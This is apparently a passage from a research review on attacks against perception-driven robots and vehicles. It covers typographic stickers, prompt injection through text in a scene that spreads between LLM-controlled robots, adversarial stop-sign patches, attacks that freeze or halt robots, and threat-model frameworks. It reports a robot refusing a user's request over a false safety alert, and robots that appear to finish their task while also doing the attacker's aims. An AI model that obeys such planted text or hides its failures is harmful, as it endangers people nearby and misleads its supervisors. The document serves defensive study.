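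Iranmanesh and Liu placed such a sticker where the robot would probably see it before it reached the real object. They started with 1,199 tasks, but even without an attack the robot completed only 10 and got as far as the final placement in another 49. They used these 59 tasks for the attack so that they could attribute any new failure to the sticker. The robot took the wrong object in 40 of them, or 67.8%. It picked up the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three.

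A stricter matching rule wouldn't have helped. In runs without an attack, wrong objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and the objects the robot was looking for scored 0.28 to 0.30. The stickers scored in the same range as the right objects, so any cut-off high enough to reject the stickers would also have rejected the right objects.

The robot's software also wrote each label, including the false one, into a three-dimensional map of the home and didn't check it again, so one misreading was enough to determine the rest of the task. In several runs, the robot detected the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds, and then went back to collect it because of the label stored in the map.

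The 67.8% figure is poor evidence of how many household robots have this weakness, because Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot themselves. The original software used a detector that doesn't respond to written words in this way. They made the change to imitate other robots that use CLIP or similar models, and they report that the attack also worked on one such system, which only navigates. The simulator also let the robot pick up anything within reach without modelling the contact. A real gripper that could lift the knife might fail to lift a sticker off a table.

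Iranmanesh and Liu proposed but didn't test three software changes. The robot could wait until it has seen an object from several viewpoints before adding a label to the map, treat any object with printed text on it as suspect, or look again just before grasping. A second look may not be enough alone, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object, and the same model would probably give the same wrong answer.

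### Text that spreads between robots

When one model controls several robots, text that one robot sees can affect the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini controlling the robots. The robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, and the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg. The study inserted the attacker's text directly into a robot's list of observations, as if its camera had already read a notice. A real camera would sometimes misread or miss the notice, so the reported attack success rates are an upper limit.

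With a single robot, a plain command placed among the robot's observations achieved only 20% of the attacker's aims. The same demand presented as a kitchen safety notice achieved 70%. A false report of a fridge fault disrupted the robot's assigned task even more, and no groceries reached the fridge in any of ten runs. Half of those runs delivered the report through the task instruction. Longer attacks were harder. Across three ways of framing the text, the robot achieved an average of 63% of the attacker's goal when it took two steps, but only 15% when it required four steps in order.

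The researchers then used two robots, called Alice and Bob, and gave the safety notice to only one of them. When Alice received it, Bob took part in the attack in all five runs, although Bob's own observations contained no mention of it. Alice never took part when Bob received the notice. With three robots, text given to the first led each of the other two to take part in 60% of runs, while text given to the last affected neither of the others.

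The robots affected each other because a single request gave the model all their observations and asked for an action for each robot. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the robots in that request, saying the model had already chosen Alice's action before it encountered Bob's text. That explanation seems wrong, because a language model receives the whole request before it starts to answer. The model may instead have tended to give the destructive job to a robot later in the list, since Bob carried out most of the attacker's actions even when Alice had received the notice. With only five runs per condition, the reason remains uncertain.

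In three of the five runs in which Alice received the notice, the robots finished putting away the groceries and also did at least part of what the attacker wanted. A supervisor who checked only whether the groceries were in the fridge would have thought everything had gone well. Sending the model a separate request for each robot reduced the problem but did not remove it. The robots still shared a memory and a task list, through which the text's effects might spread.

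### Three defences and what they cost

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences on their sorting table. The first was a warning in the prompt telling the model to ignore any instructions it saw in the scene. The second was a check by the same model in a new conversation. It received the picture, the operator's command and the proposed plan, and had to correct the plan if it didn't follow the command. The third was text masking, in which a program covered any text it found in the picture before the model saw it. The table gives the attack success rate with each defence.

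| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning adds almost no overhead, but it was unreliable with GPT-4o. When the command spelled out the sorting rule, the model still followed two of the notes every time. The second check needs an extra request to the model, which takes time. Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but the conditions were easy because the notes were always in the same place on the table and nobody redesigned them to get past the text detector. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that ordinary text-recognition software often misses low-contrast writing.

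None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit when the note was harmless, but sorting fruit doesn't require reading. A robot that hands out medicines has to tell apart boxes that may differ only in their labels, and masking would make those boxes look the same. Samarakoon and colleagues mention medicines, warehouse shelves and kitchen packaging as cases where their defences might do harm, but they didn't measure the effect. The warning and the second check could in principle let a robot read a label while refusing written orders, but a false label could still mislead it.

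Chang and colleagues measured a similar drawback in a program that edits pictures on request. Some pictures contained misleading instructions, and others contained legitimate notices, such as a copyright warning. Without a defence, a GPT-4o version of the program followed 8% of the misleading instructions and 56% of the legitimate notices. A filter that removed any embedded instruction or warning reduced both figures to zero.

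### A wet-paint note, an artwork and a road worker

Chang and colleagues use the term trust-boundary confusion for a system's inability to tell which text in a scene should influence it. They demonstrated the problem with a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. A user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware that the paint on the toy was still wet. A handwritten note beside the toy warned people not to touch it. The arm should have stopped and told the user, but GPT-4o produced a plan to move the toy despite the note.

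In the second demonstration, the text was part of a nearby artwork and happened to sound like an order to stop. The arm should have continued, but GPT-4o raised a false safety alert and refused the user's request. A rule to ignore all text would have prevented this mistake but guaranteed the first one, and a rule to obey all text would have had the opposite effect.

The researchers' own defence makes three requests to a model. The first lists any text or symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request and decides whether they are a legitimate constraint or should be disregarded. The third makes the plan. This defence handled both the note and the artwork correctly. The next table gives results for five of the seven models in a larger test. The researchers counted a model as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's instruction than to the user's request.

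| Model | Misleading text followed, no defence | Helpful text followed, no defence | Misleading text followed, with defence | Helpful text followed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

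GPT-5 would have looked perfectly secure in a test that used only misleading text. But without the defence it also ignored nearly every legitimate warning, although it could read them. A robot that behaved this way would ignore a prankster's sign, but also pick up the wet toy despite a real warning.

The defence relies on text being plausible, and an attacker can write plausible text. If someone puts a false wet-paint note beside a dry toy, the robot has the same evidence as before and should presumably make the same decision. Sometimes the rest of the scene can contradict the text. When Chang and colleagues repeated the rooftop attack from *CHAI*, their defence rejected the sign because people were visible on the roof. But a camera often can't tell whether paint is dry, so the robot would have to ask someone or risk being wrong.

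Designers can limit that risk by letting unverified text make a robot more cautious but never less so. A false wet-paint note would then cause a delay, while a false claim that a crowded roof is safe would have no effect. This rule would suit a robot arm in a workshop. It would work less well for a machine that can't stop safely, or against an attacker who wants the robot to stop, like the one who reports a fault in the fridge.

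Road workers are a harder case because they use signs to tell drivers to go as well as to stop. A worker may need to wave a car past a red light or into the opposite lane. Burbano and colleagues note that videos already show driverless cars struggling with workers who direct traffic. Requiring proof of identity works for a smart speaker that takes orders only from one household, but there is no fixed list of people a car should obey on a public street. A car that ignored all signs held by people would get stuck at the roadworks.

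Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction suits the robot's surroundings, physical state and mission. For a car at roadworks, cones and machinery make a worker's sign more believable, although an attacker could bring cones too. The car could also follow the sign only within fixed limits, such as never driving into an obstacle it has detected. That limit would have blocked the command to drive into the vehicle ahead in the *CHAI* test. It wouldn't help if a forged diversion sign sent the car towards a collapsed bridge that its sensors couldn't yet see.

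## From a wrong perception to a physical accident

A system-level effect is a change in the machine's behaviour caused by an attack, rather than just a change in one model's output on one image. In *CHAI*'s simulated landings, the attack had a system-level effect because it made the drone fly to the debris-covered roof. The stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign had no such effect, because the classifier wasn't controlling a machine.

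An attack's success on single images can overstate or understate the danger. A car that misses a stop sign in one frame has another chance to detect it a fraction of a second later. But a robot arm that misjudges the position of a glass may knock it off the table, and a correct estimate from the next frame can't undo the damage.

### Stop signs that vanished from most frames

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, checked whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car drive past one without stopping. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors, all now old, still found the sign in each stretch of road. They then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car, whose software tracked the sign, planned a path and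 controlled the brakes.

The most successful attack hid the sign in 71% of frames. Yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line under any attack, in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph.

The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine stretches of road, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLO v2, found practically no signs with or without the attack. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for an ordinary stop sign was about 66%. The outcome depended on whether the detector found the sign before the car had to brake. In another test, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

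After that, the tracker took over. A tracker keeps an object on record for a while even if the detector misses it in later frames. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on attacks against driving software, reports the same effect in its own simulations. Attacks that worked well at close range came too late, because the car already had the sign on record and kept to its decision to stop.

When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and how large the sign appears at each distance, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points, so the results above don't show that stop signs are safe.

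### Margins and emergency brakes

A planner that slows down early or keeps a long gap can tolerate a late detection, and it can also react to what happens next. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations for testing, notes that attacks usually succeed less often when the car under test can brake or steer in response than when it follows a fixed recording.

An emergency brake can prevent some of the accidents that the remaining errors would cause, provided it doesn't depend on the same false information. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that runs on more than 300 car models. In a simulator, they made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was. Without any safety mechanism, every run ended in an accident.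 An emergency brake with its own sensor prevented all of these accidents, while one that used the false distance prevented only 19%. When the attack affected the steering instead, even the brake with its own sensor prevented only 41%. The researchers inserted the errors directly into the software, so the experiment doesn't measure how often patches would cause them.

Safety mechanisms can also interfere with each other. When an attack misled both distance and steering, a simulated human driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding an emergency brake and limits on acceleration and braking lowered this to 52%. The limits look like the bigger problem, because in Chen and colleagues' results, a driver with the limits and no emergency brake prevented only 38%. They instead blame the emergency brake for overriding the driver.

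### Published attacks on four commercial cars

The Irvine group later tested published attacks on four cars that people can buy, from model years 2023 and 2024 (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). The four come from a list of five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), and the team hasn't revealed which one it left out.

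One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five combinations of car and sign. For each combination, the researchers tried six versions of an attack meant to hide the sign from the car. They computed the patterns using three published methods and two public detectors, without access to the cars' own models. They drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and checked whether the car displayed the sign when a driver would have needed it.

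Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time, and the other two, both stop-sign attacks on the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models whose internals the attackers couldn't see. The reported rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never fooled any car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% fooled one car on all three runs.

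Three runs are very few, since an attack that works half the time will still fail all three in one case out of eight. The low speed also made the attack harder, because a car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres and the sign had to stay hidden for all that time. At 50 km/h, it would have had to stay hidden for less than 4 seconds. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

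The researchers then investigated why the attacks had failed. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute before driving past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, in every trial. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

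With such a memory, detecting the sign once is enough to defeat a hiding attack. The team thinks this may be a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the only reason, because the car without the memory resisted all six attacks, and the car fooled by two attacks had the memory.

### Correcting the success rate

Suppose a car needs a clear view of a sign for t seconds to store it. If the car travels at speed v and can normally detect the sign from a distance d, its approach contains m windows in which it could store the sign:

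m = d ÷ (v × t)

An attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed in every window. One who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there has to succeed in only one. If f₁ is the attack's success rate in the first window, f₂ in the second and so on, then:

hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Researchers don't always measure success over stretches of road that match these windows. If they measured n stretches, the paper's version of the formulas uses the success rate for each stretch and raises each factor to the power m/n.

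If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five windows, the usual average is 50% for both hiding and appearing attacks. The corrected rates are 3% for hiding and 97% for appearing.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the correction to the three hiding methods, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. On individual frames, the second method hid real signs about three times as often as it produced false ones, but after the correction it succeeded 45% of the time at hiding signs and 88% of the time at producing false ones.

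Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one window doesn't make success in the next more likely. If it does, the formula underestimates the true rate for hiding and overestimates it for appearing.

### A hundred chances to see a sign

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is:

13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 14 metres

If the car's camera can first see a stop sign at 60 metres, the car has 46 metres, or about 3.3 seconds, before it must start braking. At 30 frames per second, the detector receives about 100 frames in that time.

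Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and that a single detection is enough to make the car stop. If each frame were independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them would be:

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

That is about 3 in 100,000. A chatbot that reads a web page once gets no such series of second chances.

*A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that stopping distance varies with the brakes, the tyres, the load and the road surface. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3.5 m/s², the car needs 28 metres to stop and has only about 70 frames in which to detect the sign. The chance of missing it in all of them rises to about 6 in 10,000.

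The assumption of independence matters far more. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the sign from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. In the following table, the attack's average success rate stays at 90% of frames, and only the number of frames that succeed or fail together changes.

| How the 100 frames behave | Chance that the sign stays hidden |
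|---|---|
| Each frame independent | 0.003% |
| 10 groups of 10 frames | 35% |
| 4 groups of 25 frames | 66% |
| All 100 frames together | 90% |

In the last row, the pattern suits the conditions on nine out of ten approaches and hides the sign throughout each of them, but on the tenth it never hides it. A test that reported only the 90% average couldn't distinguish this attack from the one in the first row.

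Assuming that the car needs only one detection also makes it look safer. If the software responded to a sign only after detecting it in three frames in a row, to avoid braking for brief false alarms, an attack with an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame would succeed about 92% of the time.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a car's perception is safe enough, explains when perception errors can reasonably be treated as independent from frame to frame. Errors caused by rain or snow may be independent, but those caused by the way another car's surface reflects light will recur for as long as that surface is in view. An adversarial patch is similar to the reflective surface because it stays on the sign. However, the 2023 simulation from Irvine dropped detections at random within each stretch of road, which treats the missed detections as independent.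 Its finding that no attack made the car cross the line may therefore be too reassuring.

Most of the danger comes from long runs of missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker drops a stationary car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If a detector independently missed one frame in ten, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion. If the stationary car's paint caused the misses, the chance could be close to one in ten.

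Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and had it follow another vehicle to a red light. They hid that vehicle from the software for periods of different lengths. Collisions fell as the software detected the vehicle in more frames, but only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

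Short interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing the road. In that test, the software detected the pedestrian in every frame but often failed to recognise them as the same person as before, so it couldn't calculate their speed. When this recognition failed about half the time, the car didn't predict that its path would cross the pedestrian's, and it didn't brake.

### How a small error grows

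An error can lead to a worse one, as in Chen and colleagues' simulations of OpenPilot. The false distance made the car drive closer to the one in front. At about 2 metres, the camera software could no longer detect the other car, so OpenPilot accelerated into it.

When a VLA commits to a chunk of movements, it processes no new image until the chunk ends, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains. The robot therefore corrects none of its existing error during the chunk, so k is 1 in the formula used earlier (next e = k × e + d).

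*SilentDrift* (2026) exploits this with a backdoor, but errors from other causes can add up in the same way. An extra millimetre per movement becomes 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50, enough to make a robot miss what it is reaching for. If the robot took a new image after every movement and corrected half of its error each time, the drift would settle at 2 millimetres. Chunks also make an attack harder to spot, since the attacker needs to mislead the model only when it plans. A monitor that checks the camera images has nothing to examine during the movements that follow.

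*When to Switch* (2026) finds that, even without an attacker, errors grow with chunk length and cluster where a robot switches from one part of a task to the next. Shorter chunks would help, but the robot would spend more time waiting for the model.

Feedback also makes an attack's effect harder to measure. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving VLAs, notes that even unattacked runs in a simulator drift from the reference path. It therefore subtracts the drift of an unattacked run from the drift of the attacked run, and counts the attack as successful only if the difference stays large for several steps in a row. An average over the whole run could hide a small early deviation that caused a serious failure later, and the largest deviation at any single step might reflect only a brief wobble.

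### Why stopping isn't always safe

A car's closest equivalent to a chatbot's refusal is a minimal risk condition, the state it should reach when it can't safely continue. To get there, the car usually slows down, pulls over if possible, stops and switches on its hazard lights.

In a minimal risk condition, the risk is only as low as the car can make it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes this from a safe state because the remaining risk may still be higher than people will accept. The risk can also rise after the car has stopped. *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a car on the hard shoulder that has to move again because the traffic around it has changed. The paper suggests that a car shouldn't drive where its only available stop would be unacceptable, even if it can drive there well.

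Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected news reports and official records of driverless vehicles that stopped in the wrong place. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. In another case, a car ran over a pedestrian and then stopped with the person pinned under a tyre. Tandon and colleagues say that stopping there caused more harm. These sources can't show how often stopping goes wrong compared with how often it prevents a crash.

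Other machines have fewer ways to stop safely than a car, and no single way is safe for all of them. A drone in flight can't switch off its motors without falling, and if it hovers while it checks whether the ground below is safe, its battery will eventually run out. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, while one that freezes may leave a hot pan above someone's hand.

### Stopping as the attacker's aim

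In security, availability is a system's ability to do its job when someone needs it. An attack on availability can succeed without making a robot do anything dangerous. A competitor might want to stop a warehouse's robots, or a thief might want a delivery drone to land early.

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses computed images to make a VLA stop acting and ignore later instructions. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models and four sets of robot tasks, and a single image could work against many instructions. An operator who noticed the problem and ordered the robot to move away might therefore get no response.

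An attacker can also exploit a robot's safety training. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks on availability, describes an attack called Semantic-DoS, which adds a few safety-related words to a robot's audio input. The robot then halts to protect people who are in no danger. The attack caused a hard stop in up to 98.3% of cases, and it needed no jailbreak because the model was behaving as trained.

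The memory that protects commercial cars against attacks that hide signs could make it easier to fool them with false signs. A false stop sign has to fool the car only once, and the car may then keep it in memory until it has passed the spot. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four real cars, so their 6.7% success rate doesn't measure how easily someone could make those cars respond to a sign that isn't there.

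## Threat models: who the attacker is and what they can do

The 6.7% success rate on commercial cars applies only to an attacker who wants to hide a real sign, has no copy of the car's perception model and can put an altered sign beside the road. An attacker who wanted to create a false sign, or who had a copy of the model, might get a very different result from the same car. A threat model for perception-driven control therefore has to include the attacker's goal, what they know about the model, where and when they can be present, and which changes they can make to the scene.

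### Goals, knowledge and timing

An attacker might want the machine to do the wrong thing, to stop, to hand over its cargo or to reveal what its camera sees. To spy through the camera, an attacker usually has to compromise the software, as with the DJI vacuums, because a person standing in front of a camera can't see its pictures. People can also change what a camera sees to avoid being watched, for example by wearing a pattern that makes a police drone's detector miss them.

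*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists attackers' motives from EVITA, a European vehicle security project. They include insurance fraud, getting a driver fined, clearing the road ahead of one's own car and ruining a manufacturer's reputation. Few of these require a crash, so a manufacturer that considers only attackers who want to injure people will miss most of them.

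The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, and black-box attackers have little or none. According to NIST, black-box attacks are the most practical, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. But someone on the pavement can't show a passing drone 1,000 pictures and see the model's outputs. They would need to buy the same drone or find out which model it uses.

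There is relatively little research on attackers who act in the physical world without access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on machine vision, of which 20 assume white-box access and only six are both physical and black-box.

The attack also determines when the attacker must be present. An attacker can put up a printed sign on Monday to target a drone delivery on Thursday, but one using a lamp has to be there during the few seconds when the drone descends.

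### Three ways to define the allowed changes

Researchers who want to know whether an attack is possible have to define what the attacker may change. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1. The three usual definitions are:

small change: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

patch: x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every pixel i outside a region R of limited size

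plausible scene: x′ = camera(s′), where s′ is any scene that could plausibly occur

Small changes are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a toy detector multiplies three pixels by 2, −1 and 3, adds the results and reports a person if the total is above zero. On one image, the pixels are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the total is 0.2 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 0.9. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, the most they can lower the total is:

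0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6

The total stays above zero, so no attack within this limit can hide the person. A different attacker might have a patch that covers only one pixel but can give it any brightness. Turning the third pixel black would remove its 1.2 and bring the total down to −0.3, so the detector would miss the person. The calculation is much harder for real networks, which have millions of weights and aren't simple sums. Mathematicians can still prove, for some models and images, that no attack within a set limit can succeed.

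Someone on the street can rarely make such small, precisely chosen changes to every pixel. The changes are more practical for an attacker who already has access to the camera feed, like the one in *AdvEDM*.

An attacker can add faint noise to every pixel of an image, or use a sticker or poster to change a few pixels a lot. One common way to measure an image change is to square the change at each pixel, add the squares and take the square root. Changing all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 greyscale image by 8 brightness levels out of 255 gives 8 × 224 = 1,792. Changing a 30-by-30 patch by 200 levels gives 200 × 30 = 6,000, although the patch covers less than 2% of the image. A robustness proof for changes of up to 2,000 would therefore cover the noise but not the sticker. Liu and colleagues also call the size of the pixel change a poor proxy for the risk to a robot, because errors can build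 up as it moves.

The patch definition suits stickers and posters better, and it can still support proofs. A 32-by-32 patch fits into a 224-by-224 image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, so an engineer can at least list them all. But a fixed size limit is a problem when the camera moves. A board that covers 2% of the image when the drone is 12 metres away covers 32% at 3 metres, so a guarantee against 2% patches would stop applying during the descent. The definition also leaves out glare that spreads across the lens and shadows that cover the whole scene.

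Only the plausible-scene definition includes everything an attacker could do on a real street, such as moving a landing pad, parking a van in front of a sign or wearing a costume. But nobody has defined "plausible" mathematically. Plausible changes can also alter the right answer, whereas with small changes researchers can assume that it stays the same and count any change in the output as a mistake. If someone puts a real ladder on the lawn, the drone should change its plan, so a proof that its output stays constant would show that it ignores the ladder.

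| Allowed changes | Who could make them | Mathematical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | Mostly someone inside the camera feed | Proofs exist for some models and images |
| Any change inside a patch | Someone with a sticker, poster or screen | Possible if the patch stays below a fixed size |
| Any plausible scene | Anyone on the street | No general method, because nobody can define the set |

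### What the frameworks cover

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the car industry's standard for cybersecurity engineering. An analyst who follows it starts with an asset, such as the messages that control the brakes, and the damage that interfering with it could cause, such as a collision. The analyst rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe, then works out the paths an attacker could take and how feasible each one is. The analyst combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

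The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods. The simplest rates an attack by the attacker's distance: high for one over a network, medium for an adjacent one, low for a local one and very low for a physical one. Another uses a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

A physical attack has an attack vector value (V) of 0.20. Even if attack complexity (C), required privileges (P) and user action (U) all take the values most favourable to the attacker, the exploitability score (E) reaches only about 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou (2026) conclude in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that both methods give every physical attack the lowest rating, however weak the vehicle's protection is.

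To attack a vehicle's chips, an attacker needs to handle the hardware. An attacker's sign never touches the vehicle and sends no message over a network, so it isn't clear how an analyst should classify it. Calling it physical gives it the lowest feasibility rating by default, while calling the same sign adjacent gives it a medium rating.

The remaining method, called attack potential, adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. It can score attacks that use signs, and researchers have applied the standard to altered scenes. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) mentions an earlier analysis of vehicle perception that included adversarial traffic signs. A 2024 review of attacks on vehicle cameras, also titled *SoK*, used the standard's impact and feasibility ratings to assess the attacks in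 35 papers. But the assets that Abouelnaga and Jakobs give as examples are mostly devices, software and data. Their worked example on speed limits adds roadside units that exchange messages with cars, but not printed signs or anything else a camera might see. An analysis therefore covers the scene in front of the camera only if the analyst thinks to include it.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry on Physical Environment Access explains that attackers can influence a model through the place where it collects its data. The July 2026 release rates the maturity of this technique as "Demonstrated". It rates prompt injection in general as "Realized", apparently a higher grade for techniques that real attackers have used, but indirect prompt injection, which reaches a chatbot through a web page, is also only "Demonstrated".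 By this measure, the evidence for attacks through physical surroundings is about as mature as the evidence for attacks through web pages.

MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links them to attacks through the digital objects both involve, such as files and logins. Its page for MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* lists no such objects, and neither does its page for *Physical Countermeasures*, which covers printed patterns, disguises, decoys and lights aimed at sensors. An engineer who looks up either attack there won't find a suggested defence.

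NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goals are to make a system misbehave, to make it unavailable or to extract private information. The part of the taxonomy on models that classify or predict has one paragraph on "physically realizable attacks", which covers spectacle frames that fool face recognition, stickers on stop signs and *ShapeShifter*. A separate part covers attacks on generative models, including indirect prompt injection. A robot with a vision-language model (VLM) belongs in both parts. The same person could put up a board that makes the robot's detector miss a car, which would go in the first part, or a board with false instructions, which would go in the second.

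NIST leaves conventional hacking to other taxonomies. A delivery company that relied on NIST's alone would therefore never consider a stolen password.

### Rating three attacks on a delivery drone

A delivery drone might use a VLM to choose its landing spot. ISO/SAE 21434 is for road vehicles, but its method can be applied to this drone as an illustration. A neighbour might put up a printed sign to make the drone land in his garden. Someone else might shine a light into its camera, and a third person might steal the account of an employee who manages the fleet.

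The next table uses the point values from the standard's annex, as Breier and Hou list them. Fewer points mean an easier attack. A total of 0 to 13 is high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The level for each factor is a judgement, and another analyst might choose differently.

| | Printed sign | Light source | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
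| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 8 | 21 | 11 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | High |
| Impact | Moderate | Major | Severe |
| Risk value | 3 | 2 | 5 |

To design a good sign, the neighbour needs to know roughly what task and instructions the model has, as in *CHAI*. He has plenty of opportunity because the sign stands on his own land. The person with the light needs to know almost nothing about the model but has to hit a small moving lens at the right moment. The thief can act only until the company notices and blocks the account.

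The sign attack results in the loss of one parcel, but the drone can still see people on the ground, so the impact is moderate. The light could blind the drone while it checks for people, so the impact of that attack is major. An attacker with the stolen account could redirect the whole fleet. The risk values follow the standard's example matrix. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives the values for the sign and the account, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) gives the value for the light.

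The sign's rating changes easily with the analyst's assumptions. If a stranger had to put it in a customer's garden unnoticed, the window of opportunity would be rated difficult, the total would rise to 17 and the risk would fall to 2. If the sign could make the drone treat an occupied lawn as clear, its impact would be major and the risk would be 4. Under the method that rates attacks by distance, an analyst who classed the sign as physical would give it a risk of 1. Breier and Hou found the same spread, from 1 to 4, for a single attack on a chip. They also cite industry researchers who complain that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

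Publishing an attack also changes its rating. The first person to find a sign that works might need up to six months, which scores 17 points for time instead of 1. That would raise the total to 24 and make the feasibility low. For anyone who copied the published sign, the total would be 8 again. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack by how hard it is for the people who copy it.

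The stolen account has the highest risk value under all of these assumptions, so a company with a limited budget should protect its logins before it deals with signs. If better logins raised that attack's total to 20 points, its risk would drop to 3, the same as the neighbour's sign.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposed robotaxis, began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. Each car stopped and stayed there until someone removed the cone. This was a deliberate attack on availability that required no knowledge of the cars' machine-learning models. The car seems to have correctly detected an object where there shouldn't be one and stopped, as its designers would have wanted.

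In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car and asked the woman inside for her phone number. They exploited the car's intended behavior, since it correctly detected them and did not move.

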